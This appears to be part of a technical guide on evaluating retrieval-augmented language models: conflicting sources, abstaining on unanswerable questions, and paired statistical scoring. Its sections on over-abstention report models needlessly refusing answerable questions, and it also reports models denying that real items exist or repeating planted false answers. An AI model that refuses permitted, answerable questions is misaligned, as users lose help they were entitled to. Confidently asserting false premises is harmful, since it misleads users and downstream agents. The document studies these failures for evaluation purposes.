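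*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) extended the name-swapping test of Longpre and colleagues from one passage to many, altering only some of them. It also tested changes that removed a passage's support for an answer but kept the name. For example, an evaluator might change "Burnham became Prime Minister" to "Burnham did not become Prime Minister". According to Liu and colleagues, the models largely ignored such changes and still gave a name that appeared in the passages. Models from that time may simply have been matching names to questions, but the method is still useful because a model that counts a denial as support will misjudge how many documents back each answer.

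Evaluators can test models on real contradictions with *WikiContradict* (2024), a set of 253 cases based on contradictions that Wikipedia's editors flagged. The models tested on it often failed to identify or handle the contradictions.

### What sways a model besides the evidence

A model's choice between conflicting documents depends partly on which one agrees with its memory. When Xie and colleagues gave models evidence on both sides, the models tended to keep their answer from memory, although they had readily changed it when all the evidence was against it. An evaluator can remove this influence by using invented names.

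To measure the effects of repetition and order, Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, inserted three incompatible statements into 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. Each statement gave a different capital for the invented country Xaltruvia (Dralveth, Fyrundell or Zequarith). They varied how often and where each statement appeared, and which name it contained.

Repetition had the most consistent effect. Writing a statement five times instead of once multiplied the odds that the model chose it by 63 for Llama 3.1 8B, by 8 for Qwen2.5 32B and by 2.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. With three equally likely names, this would raise one name's chance from 33% to 97%, 80% and 54% respectively. The copies added no evidence because they repeated the same claim in the same document.

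Repetition can be a useful guide, because ten independent reports are better evidence than one. The QACC annotators chose the most common answer more often than they relied on the source, their own knowledge or the date. Their choices make up the QACC answer key, so a model that simply counts documents will match many of them, whether or not the majority was right. An evaluator can separate counting from judgement by including questions where several pages copy one false report and a single reliable page contradicts them.

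The effect of order differed between models. Appearing in the last of the three statements multiplied a name's odds of being chosen by 6.2 for Qwen2.5 32B but by 0.12 for Gemma 2 9B. That name's odds usually rose sharply when the last statement ended the text. The spelling of the invented names also mattered, and Llama 3.1 8B strongly avoided "Zequarith". A test should therefore repeat each conflict several times, swapping the order and the names.

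Models can also give more weight to a page's relevance than to its credibility. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages on both sides of controversial yes-or-no questions. According to the summary in *SealQA* (2025), a later benchmark for models that use search, the models put a page's surface relevance to the question above signs of credibility such as scientific references or a neutral tone. A page that repeats the question's wording could therefore influence a model's answer more than a better-sourced page.

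More recent work suggests that models do respond to credibility when the prompt states the source. In *Whose Facts Win*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that described the same invented person or thing but differed in one detail. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the models' probabilities moved when they added a made-up source to each table. Eleven of the 13 models preferred government bodies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. These results don't contradict those of Wan and colleagues, because a label such as "Civil Registry" is much easier to notice than careful referencing.

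The language of a document can also affect which answer a model chooses. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026) tests this by placing two conflicting names in news articles in different languages, then swapping the languages and asking again. In 97 comparisons between English and Russian, GPT-5 mini chose the name in the same language both times, and in 93 of those the language was English. The paper compares this with a maximum of 1,200 comparisons and concludes that other factors decided at least 90% of cases. However, its description of the design gives 1,200 as the total for all ten language pairs, or 120 per pair, so language decided about 81% of this model's comparisons between English and Russian.

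### Correct answers that hide a dispute

A model can give an answer that one document supports without mentioning that another contradicts it. In a presentation on these experiments, Kurfali (2026) calls this conflict blindness. A check for hallucination, which looks for answers that nothing in the context supports, won't catch it.

Suppose a model reads two studies that favour fasting for people with diabetes and one that warns against it, and answers that fasting is beneficial, citing the first study. The response gets a perfect grounding score because every sentence has a source. In the test by Cattan and colleagues, the search results supported 96.2% of the factual sentences from Gemini 2.5 Flash in reasoning mode, but only 36.2% of its responses to disputed questions described the dispute properly.

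Correctness scores can also hide the problem. Cattan and colleagues checked for the correct answer only on the 228 questions that have one, which leaves out every disputed question. Gemini included the correct answer in 90.8% of those cases, but the results by category imply that only about 77% of its responses to them were suitable. One response passes the correctness check because it gives the right premiere date for *Prison Break*, even though it then adds that the season "was released" on the false date.

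Partial credit causes a similar problem on ambiguous questions. If a question has two valid answers and the model gives only one, its precision is 100% but its recall is 50%. That response scores 67 out of 100 on F1, the combined measure Ma and colleagues use for RAMDocs. A model that always left out one of two valid answers would therefore beat the best score they report.

In the experiments with invented names, models usually did not mention the conflict. Across ten models in the 2025 study, 82.6% of responses gave a single name, 14.2% mentioned more than one, and 3.1% declined or expressed uncertainty. The 2026 study included GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. When about 1,000 words of news contained two rival names for, say, a band's original singer, GPT-5.2 gave only one name in all 2,400 responses. When the news ran to about 25,000 words, it gave both names in 13 responses.

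The prompt partly explains that result, because it ended with an instruction to answer with only the full name, which discourages any comment on a conflict. The models also used as little reasoning as their settings allowed. Some of the pairs could also be read as updates, since a company can change its chief executive between two articles. When Östling and Kurfalı removed the instruction in a smaller set of trials, the models flagged more conflicts but still missed a large majority.

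In a pilot with 50 texts, however, Kurfalı and Östling found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently noticed the contradiction and usually refused to commit to one name. Those texts contained three nonsense words as rival answers, and the prompt did not ask for a name alone. The GPT-5.2 figures are therefore not evidence that newer models are worse at noticing conflicts, because the texts and instructions changed along with the model.

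Models don't reliably withhold an answer when given the option. Schuster and colleagues added the choice "Can't be answered" to their multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included no sources, nothing in it favoured either answer, yet the three OLMo-2 models gave this choice an average probability of 1% or less, while Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59.4%.

Models do better when they are told to look for contradictions. Östling and Kurfalı cite a 2025 study by Lovering and colleagues in which the best models found about 60% of the contradictions planted in documents. A test with that instruction measures whether a model can find a conflict, but not whether it will mention one when a user asks an ordinary question. An evaluator should test both with the same documents.

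Each response then needs two marks, one for the answers it contains and one for how it presents the disagreement. Östling and Kurfalı automated their scoring by counting a conflict as noticed whenever both names appeared, and they found no exceptions among the responses they read. This method suits questions that call for a single name, but it would fail on the *Prison Break* response, which presents both dates as if they were compatible. Longer answers therefore need a human reader or a judging model that has been told the type of conflict.

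## Testing whether the model withholds an answer it cannot support

A model can report both answers when two documents disagree, but when neither the context nor its memory holds an answer, it can only say that it doesn't know. A test of this should include unanswerable questions, where the model should abstain, and answerable ones, where it should answer. The answerable questions are needed because a model that declined every question would otherwise get full marks.

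### Ways to make a question unanswerable

Before 2018, most reading tests contained only answerable questions, or added machine-made unanswerable ones that were easy to spot. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) had online workers write more than 50,000 questions that looked answerable from a paragraph but were not, and added them to SQuAD to make SQuAD 2.0. For a paragraph saying that Burnham took office on 20 July 2026, a question in this style might ask when he announced his cabinet. A careless reader might wrongly answer with the date he took office. A strong system of the time scored 86 out of 100 for word overlap on the original SQuAD and 66 on SQuAD 2.0.

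A model that learned the date of the announcement in training could still answer that question, so the question is unanswerable only if the answer key requires answers to come from the context. Later methods differ in how thoroughly they rule out answers from memory.

| Method | Example | Can the model answer from memory? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a question to fit a passage that lacks the answer | SQuAD 2.0 | Sometimes |
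| Delete a needed fact from a solvable problem | An arithmetic problem that no longer gives Claire's age | Only if it has seen the original problem |
| Replace the right passages with related ones | The Civil Service passage instead of the news about Burnham | Yes, if the question is known |
| Do the same with invented people and companies | The unanswerable questions of Itai and colleagues | No |
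| Ask about something newer than both the documents and the training data | An item added to a game last month | No, except by a lucky guess |

If the answer key accepts only answers supported by the context, an evaluator can use the same unanswerable questions for every model. If the key also accepts answers from memory, the first three methods need a closed-book probe to identify the questions the model can't answer from memory, and the evaluator should expect it to abstain only on those.

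Deleting a fact seems the cleanest method, because the two versions of the problem differ in a single detail, but it works only if the question can't be answered without that fact. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) tried the method on 53 translation puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, then asks the solver to translate new ones. A program looked for example sentences containing the only occurrence of a word that a question needs. In a puzzle about Pali, for instance, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need that word. The program found at least one such example in 46 of the 53 puzzles.

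Majmudar and Filatova made two new versions of each puzzle, one without the example that the most questions depended on and one without a random example. They told three models to use only the examples provided and to write "N/A" if they couldn't answer a question. Deleting an example led GPT-5.4 to abstain on none of the 106 modified puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash on 2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 21. Claude's abstentions were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so they had little to do with which example was missing.

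Many of these answers were right, so they may not show a failure to abstain. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well after a deletion as before it, even though Gemini had judged, when shown the answer key in a separate test, that the deletion made the puzzle unsolvable. Its score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90%. The puzzles are public, so the model may have remembered some answers. It may also have worked out a missing word from its parts or by elimination, since the program treats each word as a unit and ignores shared stems and endings. Most questions in a puzzle also don't depend on the deleted example. Evaluators who delete facts should therefore score only the affected questions, after checking that people who don't know the language can no longer answer them.

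### Labelling contexts as sufficient or insufficient

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines sufficient context exactly. Let F(c, q) be the set of answers that the context c supports for the question q. The question is answerable if this set has exactly one member. If the set is empty, as it is for the Civil Service passage, the information is missing. If it has two or more members, the context does not decide between them. Under this definition the model should abstain in both cases, although under other answer keys the preferred response to conflicting documents is to report both answers.

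An evaluator can apply the idea to real search results without editing them. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, do it in two steps:

1. A language model reads the question and the retrieved documents and labels them sufficient or insufficient for inferring the answer.
2. A language model compares the tested model's response with the correct answer and labels it correct, an abstention or a hallucination, meaning a wrong answer.

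One of their labelling prompts, as printed, swaps the two definitions, so that "sufficient" means the documents are insufficient. Anyone who reuses the prompt should correct it first.

The second step needs three outcomes because the questions do have answers, as Thakur and colleagues point out. When the context is insufficient, a model may answer correctly from memory, answer wrongly or abstain. Scoring only whether the model abstained would not distinguish a remembered fact from an invented one. In Setiawan's summary of the results, strong models often answered wrongly instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient.

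A false passage can be sufficient too, so these labels give no warning of it.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Setiawan's benchmark, GRAB-RAG, measures how much this matters by putting the same questions to a model with different passages. The questions come from two datasets: Natural Questions, made up mostly of simple factual questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two documents. Each prompt contains five passages in random order, in one of four conditions:

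- supportive, where every passage comes from the documents that answer the question, with repeats to fill the five places;
- degraded, where three do and the other two are related passages without the answer;
- missing, where all five are related passages without the answer;
- misleading, where one passage has a false name or number in place of the answer and the other four lack the answer.

The model should answer in the first two conditions and abstain in the last two. It has to fill in a field marked "answer" or "abstain", and the software accepts no other format, so a badly formed response can't count as an abstention.

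Setiawan compared five policies on three models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights. The first tells the model to answer from the context and doesn't mention abstaining. The second adds that it should abstain if the context lacks enough information, and the third has it reason about this step by step first. The fourth and fifth also check the result against the model's closed-book answer. The table gives averages over the three models and two datasets. "Wrongly refused" is the share of questions a model declined when given supportive passages, out of those it had answered correctly under the second policy.

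| Policy | Answered, misleading passage | Answered, supportive passages | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstain if information is lacking | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0.0% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Compare with the closed-book answer | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Look for passages that contradict the closed-book answer | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

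Under the second policy, the models answered at most 1% of the questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when a passage was misleading. In 63% of those answers, they repeated the planted name or number. Reasoning before answering hardly helped, because the models judged whether the evidence was sufficient in the same way, just at greater length.

The result for missing evidence is less impressive than it looks because the three models rarely had a remembered answer to withhold. They answered only 12% of these questions correctly when tested closed-book. The experiment doesn't show whether a large model that could answer most of them from memory would withhold its answers as often.

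The fourth policy works as follows:

1. Answer from the passages under the second policy. If the model abstains, stop there.
2. Ask the question again without any passages. If the model abstains or reports less than 50% confidence, accept the answer from the passages.
3. Otherwise compare the two answers. Accept the answer from the passages if their wording overlaps by at least 80%, and abstain if it doesn't.

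This cuts the answers to misleading passages from 41.6% to 13.3%, but the model also refuses half of the questions that it could answer from good passages. A confident wrong memory is enough to block a correct passage, so the out-of-date model would decline to name Burnham even when given the government's announcement. A correct memory can also block a correct passage if the two are worded differently. Instead of comparing wording, the fifth policy has a separate program judge whether any passage contradicts the closed-book answer. It refuses fewer good answers, but it can't catch a false passage that agrees with a false memory. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools, and few operators would accept either unless misleading passages were common or mistakes had serious consequences.

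The 0.0% in the table is misleading because Setiawan defines answerable questions as those the model gets right under the second policy, so that policy can't refuse any of them. Comparing it with the first policy is fairer. Allowing the model to abstain changed 378 of about 3,000 responses to supportive passages from answers to refusals. Of those answers, 54.2% had been wrong, so the instruction prevented about 205 wrong answers and lost about 173 right ones. That trade is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least 0.84 times the credit for a right one.

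### Questions newer than the documents and the model

DECLINECRAFT, the benchmark by Thakur and colleagues, takes its questions from the game *Minecraft*, whose developers keep adding items and creatures. They built it in five steps:

1. Save the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. The tested system can search only these pages.
2. Collect the pages that appeared afterwards, up to September 2026.
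3. Have a language model write a short scenario from the old pages, such as a player riding a horse across the plains.
4. Pick a related fact, from an old page for an answerable question and from a new page for an unanswerable one, and have the model write a question about it.
5. Have a second language model check that the old pages answer the first kind of question and not the second.

They then read all the unanswerable questions and replaced 21 malformed ones. The finished test has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions.

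Answerable and unanswerable questions must not differ in style, or a model could identify the unanswerable ones by their wording rather than by the missing information. Thakur and colleagues discarded any question containing a word such as "new" or "recently". They then trained a simple program to tell the two kinds apart by phrasing alone, with the names of game items removed. Given one question of each kind, it would pick out the unanswerable one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

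They also checked whether any model had learned the new pages in training. GPT-OSS 120B, whose training data ended in June 2024, scored 19.8% on the unanswerable questions when given no documents. It cannot have read the new pages, so it must have guessed from the game's older rules. No other model scored higher, which suggests that none of the 27 had learned the new pages.

Thakur and colleagues ran 13 of the models both with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers, for 40 set-ups in total. The prompt let the models use both the documents and their own knowledge, and told them to decline if neither held the answer. In the single-search condition, the models received five passages. In the repeated-search condition, they could ask for up to two more rounds if they judged the passages insufficient. The table gives averages over the 40 set-ups.

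| Measure | No search | One search | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: admitted not knowing | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denied that the thing exists | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Answerable: attempted an answer | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

With one search, the models withheld answers more often where they should, and attempted more of the questions that had answers. In the tests of the research assistant MuninAI, by contrast, retrieved abstracts had made models refuse questions they could otherwise answer. The results probably differ because the abstracts often lacked the answer, whereas this search found the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions.

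Searching again made the models less likely to abstain. The drop in abstention was significant in 30 of the 40 set-ups, and accuracy barely improved. One question asked about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added after March 2025. GPT-OSS 120B made up three types without a search and correctly declined to answer after one search. After further searches, it found the page on the Magma Cube, treated the two creatures as the same, and listed the Magma Cube's sizes. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) describes failed abstention in general this way, as a correct or incorrect answer to a question the user did not ask.

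Some of the fall comes from the extra text alone. For the 11 models tested with both amounts, raising the number of passages in a single search from five to ten lowered correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7%, and repeated search lowered it to 44.9%. In MuninAI's results, by contrast, a model that could search repeatedly found most of the answers it had been missing, but those answers existed in the papers or on the web. A test of a system that searches repeatedly therefore needs both answerable and unanswerable questions, because more searching helps with answerable questions and can do harm with unanswerable ones.

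When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenario and asked only the question, correct abstention rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, with increases for all ten models tested. Real users often describe their situation, so a benchmark of bare questions will overstate how often models correctly abstain in real use.

Neither model size nor release date was significantly linked to correct abstention after one search, although larger models answered more accurately. The sample included no flagship model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Its commercial models were cheaper versions such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the lack of a trend may not extend to the strongest systems.

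Without a search, turning on thinking significantly lowered the rate of correct abstention for 8 of the 13 models and raised it for none. The average fall was 14 percentage points. After one search, turning on thinking raised the rate by an average of 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same average amount for the other seven.

### Denying that the thing exists

Much of the effect of thinking comes from premise denials, which are unfounded claims that something named in the question does not exist, like the earlier reply about copper horse armour. Copper horse armour was added to the game's wiki in July 2025 and gives 4 armour points. When asked how many points it gives, Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour and that an answer would require information on whether a copper version existed. Qwen3 32B, with thinking on,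 replied that the item was not recognised in the game and would therefore give 0 points, then offered the figure for golden armour. Llama 3.3 70B, without a search, answered 8.

Only Gemma's response counts as an abstention. A response that first says the context lacks the answer and then denies that the item exists counts as a denial. Three human annotators had trouble with such responses. Their agreement with one another was only moderate (0.57, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), though the judging model matched the majority label in 96% of the 70 cases.

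Counting denials as abstentions changes some of the findings:

- One search still helps and repeated search still hurts, though in fewer set-ups.
- Thinking without a search no longer lowers the rate. The average change becomes a rise of 1.9 points.
- Newer models now abstain significantly more often than older ones.
- The Qwen3.5 models draw level with Command A, at 73.9% against 72.0%. Under strict counting they are far behind, at 35.1% against 69.7%.

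So thinking did not make the models answer more of these questions as if the items were real. More than half of the abstentions it removed became denials. Whether a denial is worse than an abstention depends on who reads the response. A player who has just made copper horse armour will know the model is wrong. Thakur and colleagues worry more about software agents, which may accept the denial and act on it. The prompt never mentioned that the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge. Adding this might remove many of the denials.

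When a question's premise is false, the model should say so. If a player asks about steel horse armour, which the game has never had, the model should reply that it doesn't exist. Thakur and colleagues replaced 21 questions, including those about imaginary items, so their test can't show whether a model that admits ignorance about copper armour would also claim ignorance about steel armour instead of denying that it exists. An evaluator can test this by adding a few questions whose premises were false before the model's training ended and can't have become true since.

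### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention more broadly, with 20 models and 20 datasets. The questions have unknown answers, leave out necessary details, rest on false premises, ask for opinions or have answers that have since changed. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training a model to reason lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training covers. DECLINECRAFT's results agree on model size and partly agree on reasoning, but many of the abstentions lost in its tests became denials instead of answers.

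These scores don't show whether a model failed to detect that information was missing, or detected it and answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) argues for the second explanation, finding that reasoning models can internally detect, to some extent, whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

Gu and colleagues measured the two failures separately, using arithmetic problems with a missing premise and four parts of AbstentionBench, including medical cases that lack necessary details. They used a language model to judge whether each model's written reasoning identified that something was missing, then checked whether the final response abstained. In a sample of 200 abstentions, the reasoning had always pointed out the gap first. The published rates of recognition and abstention are therefore enough to divide the responses into three groups: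 those that missed the gap, those that identified it but did not abstain, and those that identified it and abstained.

| What the model did | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Qwen3 30B Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the gap and abstained | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| Noticed the gap but answered | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| Did not notice the gap | 54.7% | 47.1% |

When these models detected that information was missing, they still answered about 60% of the time. In one pattern that Gu and colleagues describe, the model identifies the missing premise, assumes a value for it and solves the resulting problem. More often, the models failed because they didn't detect the gap, which accounts for about two-thirds of DeepSeek's failures and three-fifths of Qwen's. A method that only made models act on the gaps they detect would therefore leave most of these failures uncorrected.

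Instructing DeepSeek and Qwen to check for missing information before solving a problem raised the share of noticed gaps that ended in abstention from about 40% to over 90% for both models. The share of gaps they noticed rose much less, from 45.3% to 56.5% for DeepSeek and from 52.9% to 72.8% for Qwen. The instruction also lowered accuracy on complete problems by about 3 percentage points. So both models could act on a gap once they were told they could abstain, and their remaining failures came mostly from gaps they hadn't noticed.

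Whether a model noticed missing information is judged from what it writes. Reasoning models often express doubt as they work, and one that questioned in writing whether every problem was complete would score well on noticing without detecting anything. An evaluator can check for this by running the same judge on the model's responses to the complete problems and subtracting the rate at which the judge reports that the model noticed a gap.

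### Declining questions the model could answer

The harm from over-abstention is easy to overlook because a refusal seldom looks like a mistake. A user may discover that a date they were given is wrong, but will probably stop looking if told that the documents don't contain the date. One DECLINECRAFT question asks which creature makes a cave spider run away. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking off, replied that the context did not contain the answer, even though the top passage in the prompt says that cave spiders "are scared of armadillos".

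That set-up had the highest rate of correct abstention after one search, 87.7%, but it attempted only 78.7% of the answerable questions. With thinking on, the same model abstained correctly on 73.7% and attempted 96.0%. Gemma 4 31B, with thinking off, abstained correctly on 83.3% and attempted 95.7%. Ranking by correct abstention alone would put the first set-up on top, although Gemma would be the better choice for most users.

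Itai and colleagues found a similar pattern in LIT-RAGBench, which has 54 answerable questions and 60 that call for abstention. Most of the 60 lack the necessary evidence, and in a few the evidence is contradictory or cut off. The table gives the English results for five models.

| Model | Correctly abstained (of 60) | Wrongly abstained (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 5 |
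| GPT-4.1 | 56 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 12 |

Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained on two more questions than GPT-5, but wrongly declined 15 more. It would be the better model only if an unsupported answer were more than seven times as harmful as a needless refusal. The two errors don't always trade off against each other, since Llama 3.1 8B made more of both than GPT-4.1 mini. A model that reads poorly will overlook evidence in the context and also find support for answers that the context doesn't support.

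Language and layout also affected refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly declined 8 questions in the original Japanese, compared with 20 in translation. When a long table was split across several passages and the passages were shuffled, nearly all the models failed to extract the data, and they often abstained even though the prompt contained every row. An operator could prevent many of those refusals by keeping tables whole, without changing the model.

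Whether a refusal counts as over-abstention depends on the answer key. With RefusalBench's context-only prompt and a single passage per question, models declined 93% to 99% of a sample of DECLINECRAFT's unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. With the prompt that let them use their own knowledge, they declined 5% to 19% of the answerable ones. However, only 46% of the answerable questions came with the passage they were written from, so a model that followed the context-only instruction was right to decline many of the others.

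Muhamed and colleagues built the short-answer part of RefusalBench from 100 questions that every leading model in their study answered correctly with the original passage, then introduced defects into the question or the passage. If a model refuses after that, the reason can't be that the original question was too hard for it. But this selection leaves out hard questions, which models are more likely to decline without good reason, so the rate of false refusals is probably lower on this test than in ordinary use. Setiawan reports that models chose the right response to fewer than half of the defective items in the multi-document part. A refusal counts only if it names the right kind of defect, so some of those failures may be refusals with the wrong explanation. Human checkers passed only 88.3% of the items in that part, so about a tenth may be faulty.

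To measure over-abstention, an evaluator can first run the answerable questions with a prompt that doesn't mention abstaining and keep those the model reliably gets right. The evaluator then adds the instruction to abstain and counts how many of these questions the model declines. This avoids the built-in zero in Setiawan's measure.

The acceptable refusal rate depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a model correctly declines 90% of unanswerable questions and wrongly declines 10% of answerable ones. If half of all questions are unanswerable, nine out of ten refusals are justified. If only one question in twenty is unanswerable, the model will decline an average of 4.5 unanswerable and 9.5 answerable questions in every hundred, so about two-thirds of its refusals will be mistakes. Most benchmarks contain a far higher share of unanswerable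 questions than a working system receives, so an evaluator should estimate the real share from a sample of users' questions before deciding that a cautious model is safer.

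## Scoring all the behaviours together

Averaging a system's scores on noise, conflict, disagreement and missing answers can hide where it fails. A system that scores 95% with correct passages and 5% with irrelevant ones has the same average as one that scores 50% with both, though their users would face very different problems.

Each behaviour needs its own score, because a gain in one can hide a loss in another. When Thakur and colleagues let models search repeatedly, accuracy on answerable questions rose by less than a point, while correct abstention fell by ten points.

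### The same questions in every condition

Two columns are comparable only if they cover the same questions. Setiawan could write a clean misleading passage for only 202 of 500 questions from Natural Questions and 330 of 500 from HotpotQA. Those questions were easier than the rest. With the right passages, models scored 22.6 points higher on them in Natural Questions and 10.7 points higher in HotpotQA. Setiawan therefore compared misleading passages with missing evidence on the eligible questions only. Using all 500 questions for missing evidence would have mixed the effect of the passage with differences in question difficulty.

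Using the same questions also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a model answers 200 questions with the right passage, then again with a distractor added, and its correct answers fall from 160 to 140, a drop of 10 percentage points. If these were two separate sets of questions, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would run from about 2 to 18 points, because one set might have been harder.

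With the same questions, difficulty largely cancels out. Suppose 24 answers went from right to wrong, 4 went from wrong to right, and the other 172 didn't change. The evaluator gives each question a difference of 1, −1 or 0 and calculates:

standard error = √(variance of the differences / number of questions) = √(0.13 / 200) ≈ 2.5 points

95% interval = 10 ± 1.96 × 2.5, or about 5 to 15 points

If the evaluator repeated the experiment with many new sets of questions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true drop. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired method for comparing two models, and the arithmetic is the same for one model in two conditions.

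Setiawan computes paired intervals by resampling. A program draws questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original set, then recalculates the difference between the two conditions. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. When Llama was allowed to abstain on Natural Questions, its answer rate rose from 0% with missing evidence to 74.3% with a misleading passage, and the interval for that increase was 68 to 80 percentage points.

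Both methods assume that the questions are independent. SQuAD has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. In Miller's measurements on DROP, another reading test with shared passages, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. Ten false versions of one passage are also grouped, so they are much weaker evidence than ten separate questions.

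Splitting questions into known and unknown can also leave very small sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the standard formula for margin of error with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model gets all 12 of its known questions right, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, which is clearly wrong for such a small set.

### The 2024 experiment

Shaier and colleagues tested every row of their table of desired behaviours at once, on five datasets. SciQ (science exams) and MedMCQA (medical exams) are multiple-choice. SQuAD, AdversarialQA (questions that people wrote to defeat earlier models) and Natural Questions (real Google queries) require a written answer.

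Six small models, all related to BERT, were tested on the multiple-choice questions. T5-small, T5-base, BART, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested on SQuAD and AdversarialQA, and three published T5 models were tested on Natural Questions. The paper reports 15 systems, but its tables list 14. All the models except the GPT models and the three published ones were trained on a dataset's training questions before being tested on that dataset.

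Each question appeared with its original passage, with up to ten altered passages that supported a different answer, with five random, irrelevant passages, and with no passage. The original and altered passages also appeared with an AddAny distractor, a string of words chosen to make the tested model perform worse.

The table gives the results on each model's known SciQ questions, as percentages. For conflicting passages, the correct answer is the replacement.

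| Model | Share of questions known | Original | Distractor | Conflict | Conflict and distractor | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 52.7 | 97.4 | 56.5 | 63.1 | 29.8 | 82.8 |
| BigBird | 56.4 | 99.1 | 36.7 | 75.2 | 11.0 | 78.9 |
| Longformer | 55.4 | 99.5 | 71.4 | 66.3 | 31.2 | 81.4 |
| RoBERTa | 51.9 | 99.5 | 20.0 | 73.4 | 17.0 | 76.6 |
| ALBERT | 45.3 | 99.2 | 55.0 | 69.4 | 20.0 | 80.5 |
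| DistilBERT | 49.6 | 97.4 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 1.0 | 67.9 |

The models score almost the same on the standard test (the first results column), but their scores differ by 67 points when a worst-case distractor is added. With the distractor, DistilBERT fell from 97.4% to 4.0%, although it had answered all these questions correctly with no passage. It scored 73.0% with conflict alone and 1.0% with conflict and a distractor together.

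Having the answer in memory seems to have protected the models somewhat. For five of the six, the distractor lowered scores by 8 to 11 points more on unknown SciQ questions than on known ones. The exception was DistilBERT, which scored 4.0% on both.

Scores in the two single columns do not predict the score in the combined one, so an evaluator who cares about noisy conflicts has to test them directly. On known MedMCQA questions, adding a distractor to a conflicting passage lowered BigBird's score from 47.9% to 21.3% but raised BERT's from 56.5% to 73.5%. BERT's score may have risen because the search picked words that made the original answer less likely, which would help a model switch to the new one.

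### Whether resisting noise makes a model ignore new evidence

Shaier and colleagues report that most of the systems more susceptible to noise were also more likely to follow a conflicting passage. They suggest that these systems attend to everything in the context, which helps when the text contains new information but hurts when it is noise. If that were generally true, a developer could improve one behaviour only by making the other worse.

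The paper also compares noise resistance with consistency, meaning whether a model gives the same answer with an irrelevant passage as with none. Its introduction says that systems less susceptible to noise are more consistent, but the published abstract says that they are "not necessarily more consistent".

Rank correlations calculated from the published scores can test both claims. A correlation of 1 means that the six models rank in the same order in two columns, and −1 means that the order is reversed.

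| Questions | Distractor score and conflict score | Distractor score and consistency |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ, known | −0.71 | 0.94 |
| SciQ, unknown | −0.71 | 0.66 |
| MedMCQA, known | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| MedMCQA, unknown | 0.09 | −0.31 |

The trade-off between resisting noise and following new evidence appears in SciQ but not in MedMCQA. The SciQ correlation is weak evidence because with only six models, chance alone would produce one at least as strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven. MedMCQA is also a poor test, since many of the answers counted as "known" are probably lucky guesses.

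The written-answer tests suggest the opposite. On SQuAD, AdversarialQA and Natural Questions, the T5 and BART models rank in the same order for distractors as for conflicts on unknown questions, which make up most of each dataset. On SQuAD, for example, T5-base beat T5-small and BART on both measures. This may only mean that a better reader does better at everything, but it shows that one model can lead on both measures, so the tables don't establish a general trade-off.

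The abstract is right about consistency. Models that resist noise better are also more consistent on known questions in both datasets, as the introduction says, but not on unknown MedMCQA questions. On those, BigBird lost more accuracy to distractors than Longformer did but kept its closed-book answer slightly more often (53.0% against 50.2%).

### When the scoring program is at fault

GPT-4 scored 13.4% on SQuAD when given the right passage, while T5-base, a far smaller model, scored 78.4%. GPT-4 could certainly understand a Wikipedia paragraph, so the scoring is the most likely cause of its low result.

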